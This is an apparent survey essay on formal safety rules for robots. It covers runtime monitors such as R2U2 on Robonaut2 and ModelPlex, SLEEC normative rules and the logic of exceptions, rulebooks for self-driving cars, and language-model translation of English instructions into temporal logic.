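The position sensors in the knees of Robonaut2, NASA's humanoid robot on the International Space Station, sometimes started up with an error of about 120 degrees. The control system treated this error as a large force on the joint and froze the robot until ground control in Houston had found the cause. *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*, by Kempa, Zhang and colleagues, uses R2U2, a monitor that can run directly on a chip, to identify the faulty sensor. The monitor had to fit into the spare space on the chip beside the knee, where it raised the use of logic units from 51% to 80% and of memory blocks from 2 to 27 out of 32.

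The team's first rule used a vote among three measures of position. If a knee's two position sensors differed by more than one radian (57 degrees), the rule identified as faulty the one that disagreed with the motor's encoder. A robot on the ground then developed the fault, and its recordings showed that the rule was wrong, because the encoder had jumped to an impossible 998 radians and agreed with neither sensor. The new rule divided the joint's range into six regions and treated as faulty the sensor that changed region when the encoder jumped, needing only the next two samples to confirm this. When the team replayed recorded faults through the real hardware, the monitor caught the fault, and it raised no false alarms during normal operation.

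*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* identifies writing the rule as the biggest bottleneck in runtime verification, and the Robonaut2 case supports this. The experts described the fault incorrectly until they had data. The published formula for the second sensor also contains a term that refers to the first sensor. This is presumably a misprint, but a monitor would apply it literally.

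R2U2 also monitors the power system of a small satellite, CySat-I. In mock launches on Earth, R2U2 checked 22 rules, and the satellite recovered from eight different faults introduced on purpose. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) reports that another tool, RTLola, detected all twelve crossings of a virtual boundary in flight data from the superARTIS aircraft. The team replayed old logs on a copy of the aircraft's computer, so the monitor had not yet flown.

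ModelPlex checks whether reality still matches the model used in a safety proof. Engineers first prove offline that every run of the model is safe. A theorem prover then turns the model into an arithmetic condition on two successive samples. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes the robot as finishing the proof by plugging in its measurements. Suppose the model assumes that the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared or harder. A robot that brakes from 1 metre per second should have slowed to 0.8 or less after a tenth of a second. If it is still moving at 0.95, perhaps because the floor is wet, the proof no longer applies and ModelPlex triggers a fail-safe, although a fail-safe that brakes the robot relies on the same brakes.

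*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) applied ModelPlex to robots that move among obstacles. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) tested it with several controllers in a simulator and left tests on real hardware for future work. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) combined a similar robot model with monitoring for the self-driving software Autoware.

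Newer robots use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These networks are hard to verify, which makes monitors attractive. But a slow monitor is little help, because a collision may happen while it is still diagnosing the problem, as *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out. The survey describes a monitor that learns from successful demonstrations what normal movement looks like and flags anything unusual in under 100 milliseconds. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) also looks for signs of failure in these robots' movements and includes experiments on physical robots. Such monitors detect unusual behaviour rather than forbidden behaviour, so they wouldn't flag a robot for passing too close to people if it always did so in its demonstrations.

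*LabGuard* (2026) instead places monitors derived from written laboratory rules around learned controllers in a simulated laboratory. The monitors intervened at most 0.5% of the time and did not reduce the robots' success at their tasks. The results reveal less about which violations the monitors missed, because in the main tests the safety layer itself recorded the violations.

In *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance*, Nenchev and Sotiriadis (2026) used a different monitor on a physical robot with closed software. The robot patrolled a labyrinth, where uncertainty about each area grew until the robot observed it again. They computed limits for each area in advance, and the monitor checked them all during the patrol.

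Copilot's flights are enough on their own to give runtime monitors the middle grade for use on real robots. But the rules on the drones and Robonaut2 concerned the machine's own condition, such as its GPS signal or its knee. Such conditions are much easier to ground in sensor data than "a person is within one metre", and "injure" is harder still.

### When the sensors miss a person

Suppose a delivery robot's camera fails to detect a person in a dark coat, so the controller keeps driving at full speed. The monitor receives the same data, which show nobody nearby, and reports that the robot has followed the speed rule. An enforcer, a shield or a control barrier function using those data would not slow the robot either.

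Yamaguchi and colleagues avoided this problem by using a simulator. Their rules for Toyota's Human Support Robot covered the whole system, from perception through route planning to motor control. When they sabotaged the planner, the robot hit a desk. The planner broke its rule before the robot broke the collision rule, which pointed to the planner as the cause. But the collision rule used the true position of every object, and the perception rule compared those positions with the ones the robot had detected. The simulator supplied the true positions, which would not be available in a hospital.

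One remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors. A laser scanner that stops the robot for any nearby object doesn't need to recognise a person, so it could detect the one in the dark coat. It would also stop for a chair, and it might miss a glass door or someone's outstretched hand above the beam. Separate sensors can also fail together, as Robonaut2's encoder and position sensor did just when the vote between them was needed.

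Engineers can also assume the worst about each measurement. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* moves each obstacle to the worst position that the sensor's error allows. If a sensor is accurate to 10 centimetres and a person appears to be 1.05 metres away, the monitor uses 0.95 metres, and the robot slows down. This handles inaccurate measurements but doesn't protect a person who produces no measurement. A stricter rule would assume that someone might step out of any place the sensors can't observe. The robot would then slow down at blind corners, but the rule wouldn't help if the camera had a clear view of a person and the software failed to detect them.

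A third approach is to monitor the robot's perception. People don't vanish, so a monitor can report an error if someone disappears from the middle of a room between two images. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds a verdict of "undefined" for rules whose terms the monitor can't determine, which is better than assuming that the robot is following them. But the first kind of monitor will miss a person whom the software has never detected, and the second can return "undefined" only if something indicates that information is missing.

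A separate sensor that reacts to any object seems the most useful of these remedies near people, because detecting an object is easier than recognizing a person. However, the robot will also stop for furniture.

### Is stopping always safe?

ModelPlex's usual fail-safe is to stop, so that the robot doesn't drive into anything. This is sensible for a slow robot in an empty corridor, but stopping can be dangerous elsewhere. A drone that cuts its motors falls, a car that halts in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and an arm that freezes while pressing somebody against a wall keeps them pinned. A robot that stops in a doorway during a fire could trap the people behind it. Stopping may therefore satisfy the First Law's ban on injuring people but break its ban on allowing harm through inaction.

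Robonaut2 froze to protect the astronauts from a joint that might have been applying too much force, but freezing also left a large robot motionless in a confined space in the middle of a task. If a sensor was faulty, the robot could correct the reading and continue, but if the force was real, it needed to stop pushing. Kempa and colleagues warn that choosing the wrong remedy could be disastrous. A monitor for such a robot therefore has to identify the fault as well as detect it, and engineers have to prepare a separate safe response for each fault.

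## Exceptions and priorities: rules that give way to other rules

Suppose a nursing-home resident asks a care robot to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless she is undressed, in which case it should leave them closed and tell her why. But if she is also highly distressed, it should open them after all. In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) set out a method for turning broad principles into rules like this one. They call these SLEEC rules, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. A SLEEC rule has the form "when X then Y, unless Z" and can have several exceptions.

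Asimov's Second Law has the same form, with the First Law as its exception. People find such rules easy to write and follow. Translating them into logic is harder, because "unless" has several possible meanings.

### What does "unless" mean?

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, argue that "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" states only that the robot opens them if the user is dressed. Most people would probably also infer that the robot doesn't open them if she is undressed, but a speaker can cancel that inference. The paper compares the sentence with "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". A speaker can add "but if she is in Rome she may still attend remotely" without contradiction, so the original sentence can't have meant that Ana stays away whenever she is in Rome.

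The philosopher W. V. O. Quine read "*p* unless *q*" as "if not *q*, then *p*", which in classical logic is the same as "*p* or *q*". Because "or" works the same in both directions, "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" oddly becomes equivalent to "the user is undressed unless the robot opens the curtains". This reading also doesn't specify what the robot should do when the user is undressed, so a robot that opened the curtains then would not have broken the rule.

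A second exception causes more trouble. Let *p* stand for "the robot opens the curtains", *q* for "the user is undressed" and *r* for "the user is highly distressed". The rule could become either of these:

- ***p* or *q* or *r*.** Either exception is enough to release the robot from opening the curtains.
- **(*p* or *q*) and (*p* or *r*).** The robot is released only if both exceptions hold.

If the user is undressed but calm, the first formula lets the robot leave the curtains closed, while the second requires it to open them. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) attribute logical inconsistencies in the "or" reading to this mismatch. They replace "unless" with "if … then … else". If the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains. Otherwise, it leaves them closed if she is not highly distressed and opens them if she is.

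Troquard and colleagues reach the same result without giving up Quine's reading. They take "*p* unless *q*, in which case *s*" to mean "if not *q* then *p*, and if *q* then *s*", and they put each new exception inside the previous one. The curtains rule then has three parts:

1. If the user asks and is dressed, the robot opens the curtains.
2. If she asks, is undressed and is not highly distressed, it leaves them closed and explains why.
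3. If she asks, is undressed and is highly distressed, it opens them.

No two of these conditions can be true together, so the rule can't contradict itself. But deciding whether a set of such rules implies a particular duty is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

Researchers at York and elsewhere write SLEEC rules in a small formal language that resembles English, in which the last true exception applies even if earlier ones are false. Under Troquard and colleagues' reading, a later exception counts only if all the earlier ones are true too. The two readings give the same result for the curtains, because the robot opens them for a user who is distressed but dressed either way. They can give different results for other rules, sometimes with more serious consequences.

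### Rules that defeat other rules

Defeasible deontic logic is an older way to represent exceptions. It combines the operators of deontic logic with rules that other rules can defeat. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* defines a theory in this logic as a set of facts, a set of rules, and a list of which rules are superior to which. A defeasible rule, written with ⇒, gives its conclusion unless a superior rule that also applies conflicts with it. With O for "ought", the curtains example needs three rules:

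- *r*₁: asked ⇒ O(open)
- *r*₂: asked, undressed ⇒ O(¬open)
- *r*₃: asked, undressed, distressed ⇒ O(open)

Here *r*₂ is superior to *r*₁, and *r*₃ is superior to *r*₂. A robot that knows only the request concludes that it ought to open the curtains. When it learns that the user is undressed, it withdraws that conclusion. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion.

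The logic also has a notation for duties that arise when another duty is breached, which are the source of Chisholm's paradox. O(*p* ⊗ *q*) means that the robot ought to bring about *p* and, if *p* fails, ought to bring about *q*.

Researchers have used defeasible deontic logic to check the manoeuvres of simulated self-driving cars against traffic rules. The 2026 planning study applied it to a simulated robot arm that pushed a cube across a three-by-three grid. The rules banned the cube from the middle cell. If the robot first pushed the cube to a checkpoint without crossing the middle, a sign turned green, giving the robot a permission that overrode the ban. If the cube entered the middle cell without this permission, the rules required the robot to move it out.

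The study compared three ways of treating a plan that would break a rule, with 400 runs of each.

| Treatment of a predicted violation | Reached the goal | Obeyed the ban on the middle cell |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Count it as a cost | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Reject the plan | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The penalty for a violation equaled half a cell's width of progress, so the second robot broke the ban whenever the shortcut was worth more than that. The third robot never knowingly broke it, but it judged the cube's position from camera images and a learned model of what its pushes would do, and both introduced errors. With the true positions, it obeyed the rules 93% of the time. The robot concluded 129 times that it had to move the cube out of the middle cell, but in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't there. Adding a safety margin of four centimetres around the cube raised compliance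 with all the rules from 64.7% to 88.7%.

Compliance also depended on the definition of "in the cell". It was 65.5% if any part of the cube entering the middle cell counted as a violation, and 94.8% for the same runs if only the cube's centre counted. The logic caused neither problem, and it took about 17 milliseconds per decision, while the planner took 12.5 seconds per action.

### From dignity to a rule

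A logic for exceptions doesn't tell engineers which exceptions to include. Townsend and colleagues proposed a process with five stages:

1. Identify the principles that matter, such as dignity, privacy and autonomy.
2. Match them to what the robot can do, and write preliminary rules.
3. Look for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns that these rules raise.
4. Find conflicts between the concerns and resolve them where possible.
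5. Label the rules, assess their impact, and add the exceptions.

Respecting the dignity of an adult in care could mean addressing her by her preferred title, keeping her medical information confidential, letting her make her own tea, leaving doors open so she can move around, and helping her put on religious clothing. Townsend and colleagues expect the designers to have empathy; calling a robot "empathetic" doesn't mean that it feels any.

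They don't promise that discussion will produce agreement. It may reveal that people disagree more deeply than they thought, and some moral conflicts may have no solution. This is more realistic than expecting a machine to settle such questions, but it is a problem for an engineer who needs a finished rule. Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, look for solutions in the interaction between the person and the machine.

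Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe the step from principle to rule in more detail. A principle such as autonomy is too abstract for a robot to detect, so designers choose a more concrete proxy, which might be the user's assent. They then match the proxy to a capability, in this case recognising a spoken yes or no. The capability becomes the term humanAssents in the rule language. If the robot lacks the capability, the designers have to add it or change the rule. If they can do neither, they should cancel the robot.

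Their example is ALMI, a project that put a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, in a home to help someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps to cook a simple pasta dish and calls for support in an emergency. Three of its rules are:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | The user is occupied: remind them later |
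| R2 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | |
| R3 | The user is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The user doesn't assent: do not call for 4 minutes |

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) automates part of this work with templates that turn a model of a system's goals into SLEEC rules. This can save effort in writing the rules, but somebody still has to choose good proxies. For instance, R3 treats a missing "yes" as a refusal, although the person on the floor may be unconscious.

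### A fall and a smoke alarm

Each of ALMI's rules is reasonable on its own, but R2 and R3 can conflict:

| Minutes after the fall | What happens | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user falls and doesn't assent to a call | R3 forbids a call until minute 4 |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | R2 requires a call by minute 3 |
| 3 | R2's deadline arrives | The robot must break one rule or the other |

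If the alarm sounds at minute 3 instead, the robot can wait until minute 4 and still call before R2's deadline at minute 5. Only an alarm in the first two minutes after the fall makes it impossible to keep both rules. A tester could easily miss this conflict, because separate trials of the fall and the alarm would both succeed.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban in R3 to one minute. The robot would then have a full minute to call before R2's deadline, even if the alarm sounds at the moment of the fall. This removes the conflict, but it also means that when there is no fire, a person's refusal prevents a call for one minute instead of four. Keeping the longer ban and adding an exception for smoke would be better. Calinescu and colleagues' description of the robot in operation lets a smoke alarm override a refusal, but the rules in their table contain no such priority.

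They also fixed the rule to handle unconscious people. The ban now applies only if the user is responsive and doesn't assent, so the robot needs a new capability to check responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

Two tools find problems of this kind automatically. SLEEC-TK translates the rules into a mathematical language for timed processes, and a model checker then compares them in pairs. It detects conflicts, where no robot could always keep both rules, and redundancies, where keeping one rule always means keeping the other. SLEEC-TK can also check a model of the robot's design against the rules. In one design, the robot finished what it was doing before responding to an emergency. The tool returned a sequence of events in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot didn't call until five minutes after the fall, one minute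 later than R3 allows.

LEGOS-SLEEC examines the whole set of rules together. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, list five problems that it detects:

- **Vacuous conflict:** whenever a rule is triggered, some rule must be broken.
- **Situational conflict:** a rule can be kept in some situations but not in others, as with the fall and the alarm.
- **Redundancy:** removing a rule would not allow any new behaviour.
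- **Insufficiency:** the robot can keep every rule and still do something that people want to prevent.
- **Over-restrictiveness:** the robot can't do something it needs to do without breaking a rule.

The ban on calling for help when a person is unconscious is over-restrictive. The tool needs a description of what the robot must be able to do to find over-restrictive rules, and a list of what people want to prevent to find insufficient ones. Neither check covers an emergency that nobody has thought of.

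Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a doctor and a psychologist, tried an early version of LEGOS-SLEEC on descriptions of various systems. They wrote 233 rules, and the tool found 40 problems. They complained that its reports contained too much information. In a later test with four people, a new version left out more than 80% of the values in its reports on situational conflicts, and all four resolved the problems faster. The new version also completed words as they typed, which accounts for some of the time saved.

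### How undressed is undressed?

The tools treat "undressed" and "highly distressed" as either true or false. Assadi and Inverardi argue that both are matters of degree, and they use fuzzy logic to score each between 0 and 1.

In their example, the user decides how much each kind of clothing contributes to being dressed. A top scores 0.4, bottoms such as trousers or a skirt 0.5, sleepwear 0.8 and a dress 1. The robot adds up the highest score from each category and compares the total with a threshold of 0.8. A T-shirt and trousers score 0.9, so the user is dressed. A sock and a hat score 0.23, so she isn't, and a second pair of socks wouldn't change the total.

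The robot infers distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. It scores how well these readings fit descriptions such as "old, with high blood pressure, a high heart rate and a high temperature". Each description has a distress level *D*, which is 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. Its weight *w* is the score of the reading that fits it worst. The overall distress is the weighted average:

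distress = Σ(*w* × *D*) / Σ*w*

Suppose the user's readings fit one medium description with a weight of 0.4 and one high description with a weight of 0.5 (these weights are invented). Her distress is (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 0.9, or about 0.67. This is above Assadi and Inverardi's threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains even if she is undressed.

The scores let a user adjust the rule to what she considers dressed, but the decision still changes abruptly at the threshold. The measurements may also be a poor indicator of distress. A fever raises body temperature and heart rate, so the robot might expose an undressed patient to the street because she has the flu. Assadi and Inverardi worked through the example on paper but did not test it on a robot.

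### Enforcing nine rules

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) built SLEEC@run.time, an enforcer for SLEEC rules, which they describe in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. It collects the current conditions from the robot, works out which obligations apply, and sends the robot tasks that override its other plans. The rules are in a separate file, so engineers can change them while the robot is running.

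The researchers wrote nine rules for a robot that helps people with diabetes to exercise and follow a diet in a rehabilitation centre. One applies during training:

1. If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute.
2. Unless the patient did too few repetitions: encourage them.
3. Unless the robot has already encouraged them: ask on the screen how they want to continue.
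4. Unless the exercises have caused a physical problem: suspend the session and alert a nurse.

SLEEC@run.time follows Troquard and colleagues, so an exception counts only if all the earlier ones hold. If a patient completes every repetition but hurts a knee on the last one, the first exception is false, so the robot never considers the others and shows the next exercise a minute later. In the York language the last true exception applies, so with the same wording the robot would alert a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order to avoid interrupting sessions when a patient merely lacked motivation, and they expect other parts of the robot's software to handle severe physical problems. But a nurse who read the rule in English would probably expect it to cover the knee injury.

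The enforcer was tested on 750 random combinations of conditions, and its output matched the expected obligations in all of them. It took an average of 76 milliseconds to respond and never more than 104. However, the expected obligations were based on the same reading of "unless" that the enforcer used, so showing another exercise to the patient with the injured knee would have counted as correct.

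The tests ran partly on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, while the enforcer ran on a separate computer connected by Wi-Fi. A program on the TurtleBot simulated the conditions and the robot's actions, so the robot never had to detect that a patient was tired, ready or in pain. The researchers also demonstrated the training rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, which displayed exercises and asked for the user's input. They had not yet implemented time limits on ARI, so it could not wait for the minute of rest.

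The tests are good evidence that software can apply a set of SLEEC rules consistently and quickly enough for a conversation or an exercise session. Speed should not be a problem for larger sets either. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it averaged only 15 milliseconds for a set about the size of the largest published one, which has 39 rules. The tests provide much less evidence that the rules are right. The researchers interviewed four experts about them, all of whom came from computer science and related areas and had published on SLEEC rules, but they didn't interview patients or nurses.

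SLEEC rules therefore get the lowest grade for use on real robots. The demonstration with ARI, a physical robot, showed how it carries out obligations, but not that its own sensors can determine when they apply.

### Rulebooks

Ranking the rules can settle conflicts that nobody foresaw, whereas an exception settles a conflict in one particular situation. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a ranking system developed for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy.

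In a rulebook, a rule is a function that assigns a violation score to every possible course of events, including the movements of other road users. A score of 0 means nothing breaks the rule, and higher scores are worse. The score could be the number of seconds the car spends above the speed limit, or the kinetic energy transferred to people's bodies in a collision. No outcome is ruled out completely, because a car may have only bad options and still have to choose one.

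A rulebook also contains a partial ranking of its rules. One rule can outrank another, two rules can have equal rank, or their order can be unspecified. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule on which *x* has the worse score, a higher-ranking rule gives *x* the better score.

Suppose that a parked car blocks part of the lane, and the self-driving car has four possible paths. Each score is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise:

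| Path | Blocked by the parked car | Crosses the lane line | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop behind it | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| C: cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| D: cross the line with a wider swerve | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The rule against being blocked has the highest rank, and the preference for a short path has the lowest. The rules about the line and about passing too close are in between, but the rulebook doesn't specify their order. B, C and D are all better than A, because A violates the highest rule. C is better than D because it is shorter and they don't differ in any other way. B and C can't be ranked against each other, because each violates a different one of the two middle rules.

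Manufacturers or regulators can then add a priority. If keeping to the lane comes first, the order from best to worst is B, C, D, A. If keeping a distance comes first, it is C, D, B, A. The new priority leaves all the earlier comparisons unchanged. Adding a rule below all the others also leaves them unchanged, but adding one at the top could change any of them. A country could therefore add local rules at the bottom of an international rulebook without weakening the rulebook's safety rules.

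### Strict ranking and weighted sums

If every rule has its own rank, the rulebook is a strict ranking like Asimov's Laws, in which a lower rule matters only when the options tie on every higher rule. When a robot chooses its route this way, engineers call it minimum-violation planning. The main alternative is to multiply each violation score by a weight and add the results, much as Speedy's brain did in "Runaround".

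The two methods can give different answers for the parked car. Suppose that path B passes 0.4 metres too close and path C spends 2 seconds across the line. With a weight of 10 per metre and 1 per second, B costs 4 and C costs 2, so the car crosses the line. If crossing takes 5 seconds, C costs 5 and the car squeezes past instead. Under a strict ranking with distance first, it would cross the line even if crossing took a minute and gained only a centimetre of space. (The weights and measurements are invented.)

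A weighted sum is dangerous when the rules differ greatly in importance. If collisions and late arrivals go into the same sum, a long enough delay can outweigh a collision. Censi and colleagues therefore allow sums only among rules of equal rank. In one of their tests, the car had to change lanes near a junction with a stationary vehicle in the way. They added a penalty for changing lanes too close to the junction to a penalty for turning the wheel sharply, and the weight on turning determined which path the car chose. Avoiding the stationary vehicle ranked higher than both, so no choice of weight could make the car drive into it.

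Thresholds make strict ranking less extreme. Censi and colleagues score how closely a car passes a parked car as max(0, *C* − *l*), where *l* is the distance between them and *C* is the distance considered adequate. Any distance of *C* or more scores 0, so swerving further doesn't improve the score, and the car can use the lower-ranked rules to choose among the remaining paths. This partly addresses Clarke's worry that a strict ranking would leave a robot standing still, though somebody still has to decide which risks are small enough to count as zero.

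The scores need as much care as the ranking. A rulebook would resolve the ALMI robot's conflict, for example by ranking the smoke alarm above the refusal. Suppose that R2 scores 0 for any call within two minutes of the alarm, while R3 counts how many minutes early the call breaks the ban. The robot would then wait the full two minutes, even with the house on fire, because this satisfies R2 and minimises the violation of R3. Scoring R2 by the number of seconds between the alarm and the call would prevent this delay.

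### Whose fault is the collision?

Censi and colleagues report planning results for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe. In one test, the planner received false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were approaching at 1 metre per second. The Zoe was travelling at 9.5 metres per second, and the researchers limited its braking to 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed almost 13 metres to stop and a collision was unavoidable.

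When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner chose to swerve into the oncoming lane. It would hit the vehicle there, but the longer path left more room to brake, so the impact would be slower. The researchers then ranked collisions that would be the Zoe's fault as worse than collisions caused by others. With this change, the planner chose to stay in its lane, where it would hit a wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

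This ranking would help a manufacturer in court, but it makes a poor safety rule. Under strict ranking, the car would accept any increase in the speed of a collision caused by somebody else to avoid even the slightest collision that it caused itself. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to allow harm, whoever causes it. The kinetic-energy rule is closer to the First Law, although it covers only harm from impacts. Taken literally, it counts the energy that any vehicle transfers to people, so a car would get a worse score if it could have prevented somebody else's collision and didn't.

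At the time, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules for cars that drove themselves within a limited area. Rulebooks therefore get the middle grade for use on real robots, although the collision test used imaginary vehicles. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. They put human safety at the top and considered the order of almost everything else open to debate. They thought national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after a public discussion.

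## Translating English rules into temporal logic with language models

Most people who know how a robot should behave around patients can't write temporal logic. Engineers translated German traffic law into formulas by hand, and SLEEC rules resemble English but follow a fixed grammar. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to translate ordinary English sentences into LTL or STL formulas. A model checker, monitor or controller then uses the formula, so the language model has no part in the robot's later decisions.

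### Structure, numbers and grounding

Suppose a hospital has the rule "When someone comes near, the robot slows down quickly." Translating it involves three tasks:

1. **Finding the logical structure.** "When" means "whenever", and slowing down may take a moment, so the structure is □(near → ◇slow).
2. **Choosing the numbers.** "Near", "slow" and "quickly" need values. With the limits from the STL example, the formula becomes □(*d* < 1.0 → ◇≤0.5 (*v* ≤ 0.25)).
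3. **Grounding the predicates.** This robot's sensors have to supply *d*, and it has to be the distance to a person rather than to a wall.

The English sentence provides evidence only for the formula's structure. It doesn't contain the numbers, so a translator has to guess them or get them from somebody. The grounding depends on the robot, so the same formula may work with one set of sensors and fail with another.

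### One sentence, two rules

Even the structure can be uncertain. Fushimi and colleagues give the example "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A." Suppose that A is a children's play area. "While avoiding A" may apply only to the trip to C, or to both trips:

- **Narrow reading:** ◇≤10 B ∨ (◇≤10 C ∧ □≤10 ¬A)
- **Wide reading:** ◇≤10 (B ∨ C) ∧ □≤10 ¬A

If the robot drives into the play area after four seconds and reaches B after seven, it satisfies the narrow reading, because reaching B in time is enough, but violates the wide one. A model checker given the narrow formula would accept a robot that drives among the children.

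Fushimi and colleagues' program keeps both readings. A parser returns up to 40 analyses of the sentence's grammar, each with a score. The program converts them into formulas and merges duplicates by adding their scores. Here the narrow reading gets 68% and the wide reading 32%, so a translator that returned only the more likely formula would allow the robot into the play area. Every run that satisfies the wide reading also satisfies the narrow one, so a cautious engineer could adopt the wide reading without asking anybody.

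On 12 test sentences, the program found every reading the researchers had identified by hand. Five of the sentences were ambiguous and had 14 readings in total, of which ChatGPT found 11. But the program handles only a few kinds of expression, such as "reach", "avoid" and "and then", and it needs sentences that state their time limits.

### From structured English to language models

Early translators avoided most ambiguity by restricting what people could write. In 2008 Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, who had also built robot controllers from LTL, published a translator for "structured English", which allows only certain sentence patterns. A correct translation may still describe something the robot can't do. In their 2013 paper "Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That", Vasumathi Raman and colleagues worked on explaining such failures to users.

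*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes two later generations of methods. Researchers first trained neural networks on pairs of sentences and formulas, then turned to large language models, which are now the most common approach. DeepSTL (2022), one of the trained networks, scores about 20% on its own benchmark in recent comparisons. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models translating whole sentences in one step scored only about 70% on harder tests in 2024.

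### Asking the user

In *ClarifySTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) distinguish vague sentences, which leave out information such as a number, from ambiguous ones, which have more than one plausible meaning. Their program first checks a sentence for vagueness, asks the user for any missing information, rewrites the sentence and checks it again. It then does the same for ambiguity. To decide what to ask, it has a language model translate the sentence several times, turns the formulas back into English and compares the results.

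General-purpose language models were bad at noticing these problems. On the team's test set, GPT-4o, the best of the five tested, was right 54.9% of the time about whether a sentence was ambiguous. Three computer science students with some training scored 72.0%, and the program's specialised detector scored 93.1%.

Noticing the problem and asking about it may not be enough. In Fang and colleagues' main example, a signal *x*₂ has to decrease for "the next 30 seconds" if another signal, *x*₁, exceeds 0.2 at some time between 10 and 150 seconds. The program asks how much *x*₂ should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin when *x*₁ first exceeds 0.2. The final formula, with its time periods in square brackets, is:

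◇[10, 150] (*x*₁ > 0.2) → □[0, 30] (*x*₂ < 0.5)

This formula is wrong on both points. It requires *x*₂ to stay below 0.5 rather than decrease by 0.5, and its 30 seconds start at time zero. If *x*₁ first exceeds 0.2 after 100 seconds, the restriction on *x*₂ ended 70 seconds earlier.

Ten people with at least three years' experience of STL answered the program's questions in the main tests, and a nurse might find the questions harder. All five general-purpose models did better on the DeepSTL benchmark when they asked questions first, but worse on the STL-DivEn benchmark.

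### Calculating the numbers

When a sentence does contain numbers, the translator may have to convert them. "Within half an hour, climb above 10,000 feet and fly at 200 knots or more" becomes ◇≤1800 (*altitude* > 3048 ∧ *speed* ≥ 102.89), in seconds, metres and metres per second. Language models sometimes get these conversions wrong, so Ye and colleagues trained a small model, ReasonSTL, to call ordinary programs for durations, units and arithmetic. Companies can run it on their own computers, without sending confidential requirements to an outside service.

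In training, the model received rewards for each correct step, such as choosing the right tool and giving it the right input, and for the final formula. Steps after a wrong one received no reward. If the final formula was wrong, the correct steps received only part of their reward, so that the model wouldn't learn to produce plausible steps that led to a wrong formula.

### Restricting the output

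A language model that writes a formula symbol by symbol can produce an invalid one. English and colleagues prevent this by allowing only the symbols that the grammar of temporal logic permits at each step. This leaves 1 to 20 choices, compared with more than 32,000 for a similar translator without the restriction. Accuracy rose by 5.49% on average, and by 14.06% on subjects that were not in the training data.

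A valid formula can still have the wrong meaning. The paper's sample translation turns "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room" into ◇(red_room ∧ ◇green_room). This formula omits the box, so a robot could satisfy it by visiting the two rooms without moving the box.

Schön and colleagues' translator answers multiple-choice questions about the instruction, and a fixed program, rather than a model, assembles the formula from the answers. For "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", four questions are enough: whether the robot has to visit a place, which place, whether it has to avoid one, and which one. The result is ◇street_5 ∧ □¬parking_lot_2. The translator is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, where it takes about a second per instruction.

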